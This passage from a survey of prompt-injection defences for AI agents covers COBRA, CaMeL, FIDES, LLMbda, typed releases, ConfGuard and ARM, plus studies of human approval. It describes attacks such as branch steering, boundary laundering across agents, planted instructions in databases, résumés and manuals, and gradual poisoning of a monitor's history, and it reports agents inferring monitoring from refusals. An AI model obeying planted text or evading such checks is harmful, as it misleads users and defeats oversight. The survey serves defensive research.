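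In October 2026, some of the same researchers proposed a stronger remedy in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). They first built a benchmark of 101 tasks in domains ranging from bank transfers to medical doses. On the tasks that an ordinary computer-use agent could attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against such an agent and 89.5 percent of the time against a plain dual-LLM agent. Separating planning from reading made little difference because most of these attacks manipulated values instead of adding actions.

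In the COBRA system, the planning model limits which websites and tools the agent may use in each branch, and which values it may send, before any model reads the screen. A proxy then checks outgoing web requests and calls to MCP tools. The web request caused by a click often has a fixed meaning even though the click does not, so the proxy can recognise a loan approval whichever button triggered it. COBRA also stops if someone changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The planning model reads these descriptions, so a malicious one could corrupt the plan.

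COBRA blocked the attack in all 199 test cases and kept 97 percent of the plain dual-LLM agent's performance on legitimate tasks. But Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if an action that broke the current limits got past the proxy. The result shows that COBRA enforced its limits, but it is weaker evidence that those limits covered every harm.

On WASP, an older benchmark, COBRA's ability to block attacks depended heavily on detailed knowledge of each website. When COBRA had only a list of the sites the agent could contact, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. When it also had an approved description of each site's operations, it blocked all 14, along with 5 attacks that tried to reach other sites. Few websites publish such descriptions. COBRA also can't detect offensive comments, or check a price that appears on the screen but not in the web request.

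Planning in advance still lowered the success rate with a newer model. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0 percent of 361 computer tasks within five attempts as an ordinary agent, but 38.8 percent when it did both the planning and the reading in COBRA.

### Several cooperating agents

Developers increasingly divide work among agents. An orchestrator agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists, which it calls like tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when every agent in such a group has its own planning and reading models, the group can lack control-flow integrity even though each member has it.

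In their example, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records. The orchestrator has a reading model summarize them, then sends a notification agent a message containing the summary and a request to forward it to Julie. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model reads the whole message, including the summary. When the researchers planted an instruction in the database, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The plans of the other two agents did not change. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

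They also prove that the weakness is general. If a hierarchy has two or more such agents and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and named variables, which that model can't see. The sending agent might write "send the provided content to the recipient" and put the summary and Julie's name in variables. The controller rejects any instruction that includes material from a tool result, so the separation doesn't depend on the sending model following the rules.

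Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among specialist agents, then ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent with no protection, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own planning model and reading model, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the per-agent protection involved boundary laundering.

Two older models account for most of the 12.9 percent. Attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attacks in a large public competition succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model.

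Most of the loss of useful work came from planning in advance rather than from splitting the messages. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent separate planning and reading models lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Some of these failures would be easy to miss. A specialist that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The orchestrator had already written its plan, so it carried on with the wrong data.

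Multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent branch steering, since a tool result can still determine which of two planned instructions an agent sends. The design also assumes that each specialist receives instructions from a single parent. Agents that communicate as peers or share memory may have no clear boundary at which to separate instructions from data.

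## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and FIDES

In the example of Bob's document, the plan was sound but the address came from a file that an attacker had edited. CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES guard against this by labelling each piece of data, carrying the label along as the data moves through the agent, and checking it before a tool runs.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have written it. Researchers worked out the rules for both in the 1970s.

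*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) addresses a gap that Lampson had also pointed out: access control decides whether a program may open a file but doesn't follow the information afterwards. In Denning's model, every object has a security class, and a flow relation states whether information may flow from one class to another. A combining rule gives anything computed from several inputs the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as each input's class. For example, a report that draws on medical and financial records may go only into files cleared for both. Mathematicians call this combined class the join, or least upper bound, and Denning showed that security classes with such a rule form a structure called a lattice.

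Biba's 1977 integrity model applies similar reasoning to trustworthiness. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues describe, a program that reads data of lower integrity than its own drops to that data's level, and no program may write to anything above its level. An agent that reads a stranger's email therefore drops to the stranger's level and may no longer make a payment. It can regain its level only through endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. The equivalent exception for secrets is declassification, a deliberate decision to release them.

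### Two emails

The simplest labels have two values, such as "trusted" and "untrusted". Costa and colleagues also describe richer labels that list people. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara may read a budget, while Ben, Clara and Dan may read a staffing plan. An assistant writes a summary that draws on both. Only someone who may read both documents may read the summary, so the permitted readers are the intersection of the two sets:

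{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Possible writers combine the other way. If the same groups can edit the documents, any of the four people may have influenced the summary, so the possible writers are the union:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

The assistant now tries to email the summary to Ben and Clara. The proxy allows this because both are permitted readers. When the assistant tries to email the summary to Anna, the proxy blocks the email because she may not read the staffing plan. The proxy would block it even if the summary mentioned only the budget, because it checks the labels and doesn't interpret the text.

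An integrity rule could also block the first email. If the policy required that only employees had influenced outgoing messages, and Dan were an outside contractor, the fact that he was one of the possible writers would be enough to block it.

The system needs a way to assign the first labels to data. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which might justify trusting the address but not the body of the message. Narisetty and colleagues argue that real deployments will fail at assigning these first labels, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to do it.

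### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL's planning model writes a whole program instead of requesting one action at a time. Willison gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model receives the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the reading model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address.
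2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with a tag.
3. The reading model extracts an address, which must have the form of an email address. The interpreter records that the address derives from the email, so the address counts as untrusted too.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient.
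5. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve the address.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags and policies in more detail. Each tag records where a value came from and who may read it. Each policy is a Python function that takes the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. An attacker who corrupts the reading model can change a variable's value, but the tag still shows that the value came from an untrusted source. In the case of Bob's document, the planted address would therefore fail the check.

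CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, which is confusing because the word already had another meaning in computer security. The capabilities that Hardy proposed for the compiler give their holder the right to use a file. A CaMeL capability is attached to a piece of data and grants no rights to anyone. A policy consults it as evidence when the agent tries to use the data.

The design can also improve privacy. The planning model receives the user's request but not the contents of emails or files, so the company that runs it doesn't receive them either. Willison notes that the reading model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it.

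### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an agent without it. Results were less favourable in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. With the policy checks turned off, CaMeL completed 66.7 percent of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8 percent with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 percent with either model. The margins of error exceed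 20 percentage points, but a drop is to be expected because many banking tasks depend on a file that the policy treats as untrusted.

The policy checks had very few attacks left to stop. Across both models, 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. Garby and colleagues explain that the difference is small because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance is normally enough. AgentDojo's banking tasks are therefore a poor test of how much security labels add, although they do show the drawbacks of labels. The case for labels depends on attacks like the one on Bob's document, which need only calls already in the plan.

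CaMeL also requires people to write and update security policies, and users have to approve the cases that the policies don't settle. Willison worries that frequent approval requests will lead people to approve everything, and he admits that he still finds security policies hard to think through after two decades in the field.

Another limitation is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only when it tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and transitions. A model checker then searches every path through them for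 one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan.

In 1977, Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* proposed that compilers check a program's information flows before it runs. This approach suits CaMeL because the planning model writes the whole program in advance. CaMeLoT can even check some rules that require something to happen eventually, such as closing every incident ticket. A monitor that has access only to past events can't enforce these rules. But CaMeLoT assumes that any loop might stop or continue at any point, so it may reject some safe plans.

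### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses its next action after each result. Costa and colleagues add a label to every message, and the conversation's label is the join of its messages' labels. Software can't determine precisely which messages influenced a model's answer, so the answer inherits the conversation's label. In a basic version of this design, one untrusted email makes every later action untrusted, so the agent is safe but not very useful.

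FIDES avoids this by hiding only the data that would change the conversation's label. When a tool returns a result, the software checks each field. If the field's label ℓ is no more restrictive than the conversation's current label *c* (written ℓ ⊑ *c*), the model can read the field. Otherwise the software stores the field in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. For an email with an authenticated sender, the model might read the sender's address and the date but receive only variable names for the subject and body. The original dual-LLM pattern would have hidden all four.

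The model can still use a variable as an argument in a tool call. The software inserts the variable's contents just before checking the call, and the contents keep their own label, so one call can combine a trusted recipient with an untrusted message body.

FIDES then applies two basic policies, separately or together:

- **Consequential actions.** The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. A looser version for sending messages requires a trusted choice of tool and recipient but allows untrusted text in the body.
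- **Confidentiality.** The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *R* is the set of people who will receive an email and *S* is the set of people who may read its contents, the policy requires *R* ⊆ *S*.

With the confidentiality policy alone, a planted instruction could still make the agent send a message, but only to people entitled to read it. With the first policy alone, the agent could send private data to someone who shouldn't have it, but only on the basis of trusted input. Costa and colleagues argue that we can then assume the disclosure was intentional.

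### Answers that carry at most one bit

FIDES can let its planning model read a restricted answer about untrusted text, as in the meeting request example. Software prevents the reading model from producing anything else, and the label records the answer's type and origin. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text.

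A policy can use a value's type to make a controlled exception, which is a form of endorsement. For example, it might refuse a consequential action that depends on an untrusted string but allow one that depends on an untrusted yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of influence, and a choice among *n* options gives at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight gives at most three. This limit applies to each answer, so a series of answers can give the attacker more influence in total.

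It also measures information rather than harm. If a single bit decides whether the agent pays a bill, an attacker who controls that bit can cause an unwanted payment, so a designer still has to consider what each answer controls. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how well this exception works.

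### FIDES on AgentDojo

In their main tests, published in May 2025, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o. With policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. Those 21 succeeded because the planning model can open a variable and read the untrusted text inside. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring programs counted three, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real violation. In some cases, for example, the policy had already blocked the action.

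There were also no real successful attacks on the ordinary agent once it had labels and policies, but FIDES completes more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks, averaged over five runs.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
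| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50 percent of tasks, about 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with policies but 34 fewer than the agent with no protection. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel for two reasons. The policies there already allowed many actions in an untrusted conversation, and GPT-4o sometimes handled variables badly. With o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, its lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points, and its travel score rose to 68 percent.

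Some of the remaining failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing two variable names. Others occurred because the policy worked as intended, such as when a user asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. In one case the agent completed a task that the policy should have made impossible, which was to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's description because it was untrusted, but the agent judged the transaction suspicious from its large amount alone. Since the agent had read nothing untrusted, the policy allowed the password change.

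The perfect security score depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company would have to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will use.

Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can submit. A report might contain a planted instruction that gets the agent to open a private file. FIDES lets the agent open the file but marks the conversation as private, so the agent can no longer post a public comment without a person's approval.

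In this release, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. This default is not fail-safe, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should be stricter. If a developer lets the main model read untrusted text directly, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless something explicitly removes that text.

### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Labels that follow data from place to place can miss information that moves without anyone copying it. Denning gives a one-line program as an example:

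`if a = 0 then b := 0`

Suppose *a* is secret and *b* starts at 1. The program never copies *a* into *b*, but anyone who reads *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was zero, even if *b* is still 1, because that shows the assignment didn't run. Denning calls this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, in which the program copies a value or computes something from it.

An agent creates an implicit flow whenever it uses a secret to decide what to do. For example, an assistant might read its owner's medical test result and open a clinic's booking page only if the result is positive. The request to the website contains nothing from the test result, but anyone who sees the request and knows how the assistant works can infer that the result was positive.

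FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out forbidden explicit flows but not implicit ones. To define it, Costa and colleagues treat the actions in a run as a single function *g*, which turns the data as it was before the run into the data as it is afterwards. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two versions of the data differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires, for the actions of any complete or partial run, that

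if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

In other words, if someone repeated the same actions with different secrets, all the public data would come out the same. The assistant in the medical example satisfies this, because opening the booking page has the same effect whatever the test result was.

Non-interference is stricter because it requires the public outcome to be the same for every version of the data, even when the agent chooses its actions afresh for each one. The assistant fails this test because it would not have opened the page if the result had been negative.

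Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because non-interference would restrict their agent too much. Once the agent had used a tool that might read secret data, the software would have to block nearly every tool that could change anything public. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, make the same compromise. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer could learn from timing or the size of network messages, and the proof treats the language model as deterministic.

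### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues criticise CaMeL and FIDES for different weaknesses. CaMeL handles some implicit flows. For instance, if a program sends an email only when a secret balance is high, CaMeL treats the sending as secret and blocks it. But it updates labels only on the branch that runs, so in Denning's example it can miss what the skipped assignment reveals. CaMeL also restarts failed plans from outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL's designers knew about this problem and censor the error messages passed between attempts, but censoring them gives no formal guarantee.

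FIDES deliberately doesn't track implicit flows, and it can let small answers through as exceptions. Garby and colleagues accept that each choice is defensible, but they object that a reviewer who examines a run can't tell whether a value got through as an intended exception or as a leak.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model, and every step of a program passes labels on. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If code that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. A program can also clear a conversation, or fork it, which means working in a temporary copy and then discarding the copy. To read a stranger's email safely, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy and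 have the model read the email there. The dual-LLM split is thus one of many programs a developer could write in LLMbda.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of non-interference for every program in the language that makes no endorsements. Language models answer at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data that some observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the probability distributions of what the observer sees at the end. If the program always finishes, the two distributions are identical. If it sometimes fails to finish, perhaps because a check stopped it, they can differ by at most

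Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)),

where Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions and div is the probability of not finishing. Whether a program finishes can therefore still reveal something, which is a standard concession in this field. Lean has verified the theorem, and the proofs cover the same interpreter that calls the model in practice.

A developer who needs an exception uses the `endorse` instruction to mark an untrusted value as trusted. Reviewers can search a program for `endorse` and examine each use. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the protection of secrets.

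To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. It first develops its program on artificial data, where it can safely revise the program after errors, and then runs the finished program on the real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, twice CaMeL's score with policies. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had endorsed those contents, so the payment satisfied the policy. When Garby and colleagues prohibited endorsement, the agent resisted this attack too, but with the two models they tested this way, the agent's success rate fell from 75 to 62.5 percent and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent. The planning model decides what to endorse before it reads any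 untrusted data, so an attacker can't influence the choice directly, but nothing in the basic design stops the model from endorsing too much.

### Typed releases

Once an LLMbda program endorses a value, that value can go anywhere that accepts trusted data. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a narrower exception, called a typed release, which allows one checked value into one particular field of a tool call.

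Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that an attacker may have written. The log names the file that failed, which the agent needs to know to repair it. The agent proposes the file path, which is still untrusted. Trusted code then puts the path into a standard form, confirms that it lies within the project and satisfies the policy, and releases it for use only in the path field. This release can't select a different tool or fill in the field that records whether someone has approved the change, even if the log contains the word "approved".

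Untrusted data may reach a protected field only through a release issued for that field. The agent can still quote the log in a comment as what Santos-Grueiro calls "opaque data". If another agent later reads the comment and can act on it, the quotation counts as untrusted again.

FIDES's restricted answers limit how much information untrusted text can contribute, while a typed release limits where that information can go. A file path contains far more than one bit, so it would need free text in FIDES. A typed release can allow the path because it can only fill one field and has passed a check designed for that field. Safety then depends on the check, and a valid path can still lead the agent to change the wrong file.

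Two further rules cover what checking each field separately would miss. Some arguments, such as a database command or a change to a program's code, are themselves instructions. For these, trusted code works out the exact effect and authorises only that effect. The decision to act also needs its own authorisation, so that a log can't cause the agent to repeat an otherwise legitimate action. The gate ties all these permissions to a single record of the proposed action, and any later change to the action invalidates them. *CONTINUITY* (2026) defines releases similarly, and also ties each one to an exact value, its source and an expiry time.

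Santos-Grueiro's guarantee requires complete mediation and a policy that classifies every field correctly. The system must also record everything that might have influenced each protected field. This includes anything that might have influenced the model's choice of a value from a trusted list. If the record is missing or ambiguous, the gate blocks the action.

In 400 trials with a coding agent, no action got past the gate without the required permissions, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 trials, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the proposed change wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, the gate allowed the change but the agent failed the task.

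## What can still go wrong when every action is checked

An agent can still do harm behind a proxy that has no flaws in its code, checks every action and enforces its policy exactly as written. The agent may take a permitted action because of a false value, mislead its user in words, or act on mislabelled data. The proxy's refusals may reveal secrets. Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that such problems follow from the way these defences work and would remain even if no attacker ever got past the proxy.

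### Permitted actions based on false values

Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. An agent allowed to pay suppliers can therefore pay a forged invoice. An agent can also act wrongly without an attacker, since, as Costa and colleagues note, models sometimes misread what the user wants even when all the data is trustworthy.

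A proxy can catch some false values by comparing them with knowledge that the attacker can't alter. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes such a check for an agent that schedules machine maintenance. A prediction model uses sensor readings to estimate how many cycles of use a machine has left. The agent takes the estimate, consults the manuals and issues a work order. An attacker might plant text in a manual or slightly alter the sensor readings. If the altered readings produced an estimate of 3 cycles for a healthy engine, an ordinary tool gateway would let the work order through, because the agent is allowed to use the tool and the estimate comes from the usual source.

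ConfGuard's first check relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life can't rise, and can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. If an earlier estimate was *f* and the machine has run for *j* cycles since, about *f* − *j* cycles should remain. The monitor calculates this for the last 30 estimates it accepted and takes the median, with a looser rule for machines in nearly new condition. If the latest estimate is too far from the median, the monitor passes the decision to a person.

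The second check compares the agent's decision with the one that fixed rules produce. Each estimate has a margin of about 28 cycles either way. The rules call for immediate maintenance if the whole range is below 25 cycles, no action if it is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. In one example the estimate is 70 cycles, which gives a range of 42 to 98, so the rules call for an inspection. Misled by a planted service bulletin, the agent orders immediate replacement. It reports the estimate truthfully, so checking the number alone would not catch the problem. ConfGuard rejects the order because it doesn't match the rules' decision.

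Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on data from simulated jet engines, with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the agent. They compared ConfGuard with a prompt that told the model how to decide, and with a provenance monitor, which checks whether the values in a tool call came from retrieved text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Prompt only | Provenance monitor | ConfGuard | Both monitors |
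|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes how urgent the work is | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted text changes the part, technician or date | 18 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Altered sensor readings | 54 | 54 | 12 | 12 |

The first row for ConfGuard is zero by design, because the monitor rejects exactly the orders that count as successful attacks. The 12 percent is a measured result for a check that can fail. The two monitors complement each other, since ConfGuard does not check part numbers and the provenance monitor has no rule about which engine conditions are plausible. ConfGuard also sent 8 percent of decisions to a person when there was no attack.

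A strict rule can make matters worse if its input is false. When Arunkumar and colleagues used only the check on decisions, attacks with altered sensor readings succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent with the prompt alone. The model had sometimes cautiously ordered an inspection, and ConfGuard made it replace that with the order the false readings implied.

With one covert attempt, an attacker who knew ConfGuard's thresholds could cause needless maintenance at 4.6 percent of the points tested on healthy engines, compared with 52.9 percent when the monitor only required estimates to lie within a fixed range. But a patient attacker could raise the 4.6 percent to 63.8 percent by shifting the estimates gradually, because each accepted estimate became part of the history used to judge the next. Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0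 percent. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could make ConfGuard refer 96.1 percent of decisions to people.

Few office tasks can be checked against anything as dependable as the wear on an engine. Even a company's record of orders helps against forged invoices only if the attacker can't write to it.

### Harm through words

A recruiter asks an agent to pick the best of several candidates, and one résumé contains hidden text telling the agent to prefer it. The agent recommends that candidate, and the recruiter hires them. The proxy has nothing to refuse, because the agent only read some files and wrote an answer. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals. They expect the problem to grow as people act on more text from agents.

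One response is to warn the user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. The résumé example was one of nine scenarios, and in most of them the attack worked through what the agent told the participant. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 percent. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, so these figures are approximate.

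Alerts helped most when participants could easily check the answer. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3 to 40 percent for a cover letter, but only from 7.9 to 15 percent for a travel booking, where checking meant comparing itineraries. Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much. Participants rated a manipulated medical report as the most serious case, yet only 7.3 percent noticed anything wrong with it. Alerts could also backfire, because people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

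Even with the best of these warnings, three quarters of participants were unaware of the attack. A real product would also have to decide which answers deserve an alert, and no fixed rule can detect a misleading summary. Willison generally distrusts AI systems for detecting attacks, but he suggested that they might be useful for warning people who are about to paste private data somewhere because an agent told them to. A false alarm would do little harm there, so the detector could be overcautious.

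### Wrong labels at the source

When a user pastes a paragraph from a website into a request, the system labels any instruction hidden in that paragraph as trusted, and every later check relies on that false label.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) treats any document that a user supplies as untrusted, even one the user wrote, because software generally can't verify where its contents came from. This works if the document arrives separately from the request, but if the user pastes the text into the request itself, there is no boundary between the user's words and an attacker's.

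Developers can also cause a wrong label by leaving one out, because Microsoft's release of FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted. Treating them as untrusted would be safer, but developers would then have to label many harmless tools before the agent became useful.

A single label for a whole record can also be wrong. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of a contact record with a reliable name but an email address that an outsider supplied. The paper's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a proxy for tool calls, can label the two fields separately and block mail to the address, but a developer must first specify which fields outsiders can influence. ARM also has a risky default, which is to give a tool call the highest level of trust if it has no record of any data behind the call.

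### What a refusal gives away

An agent asks to open an employee's salary record, and the proxy refuses. The agent receives nothing from the record, but if the refusal mentions permissions instead of a missing file, the agent can infer that the record exists. It could then pass this on in an email that contains no confidential data. Error messages and response times can also reveal information. FIDES deliberately does not track these leaks, which are called implicit flows. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two of them in their own system.

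Systems that track data usually follow the results of successful calls, so a refused call has no effect on later labels. ARM also records each refusal in its graph of calls and data, links it to the next tool call, and blocks that call. ARM can't determine whether the refusal influenced the model, so it assumes that it did.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-written attacks. One relied on a refusal, another passed untrusted text through an intermediate tool, and the third used the contact record. ARM blocked each one in under a millisecond. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, missed all three. Chinaei chose these cases to isolate what ARM adds, so they don't show how often it would block harmless calls or how many other leaks it would miss. Chinaei acknowledges that a leak several steps after the refusal may get through. ARM also isn't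 designed to stop leaks through timing.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The airline agent that Reddy and colleagues studied completed more tasks partly because it could try something else after a refusal. ARM would block that next attempt. As published, its algorithm would then record the block as a new refusal and link it to the following call, so one refusal could apparently stop an agent from doing anything else.

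A gateway can reveal less by giving no reason for a refusal, as Millstone and colleagues' gateway does. But the agent still learns that the call failed, and Chinaei cites research showing that advanced agents can infer from blocked actions alone that someone is monitoring them.

### When untrusted content must decide

Some tasks, such as paying whatever an emailed bill specifies, require untrusted text to influence the action. For some of these tasks, it helps to let the text determine only which of several planned actions the agent takes, although an attacker may still steer the agent to the wrong one. Narisetty and colleagues call these tasks the deepest open problem for such defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do securely.

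The usual answer is to ask the user for approval. Users know what they meant, and may notice an unfamiliar supplier or an excessive amount. They also have the authority to make an exception, which neither the model nor the author of the email has. Approval can work very well if the reviewer is careful, as it did in the tests of Progent.

The main objection to requiring human approval is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop reading them. In 2023 Willison predicted that approval was likely to "catastrophically fail" as a security measure for this reason. He pointed out that people want an assistant so they can avoid tedious work, and approving everything it does is tedious. An attacker can also write a convincing request to deceive the person who approves it.

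### How people respond to approval requests

Recent measurements largely support the objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently pay more attention to some questions than to others.

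In a direct test of human approval, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at stake. The fall is harder to explain that way, since the stakes were low throughout the session.

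Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people and found that only three read the requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking.

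Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to decide. In 31 of the reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

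More checking doesn't necessarily expose defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences.

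### Better requests, fewer requests, or another judge

A request can be misleading even if it describes the next action accurately. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that sending the report would violate the user's instruction.

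*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four kinds of approval request. The last kind stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the report came from raw invoices and would now go to the auditor. Each of the 80 participants used one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

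| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The tool call, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

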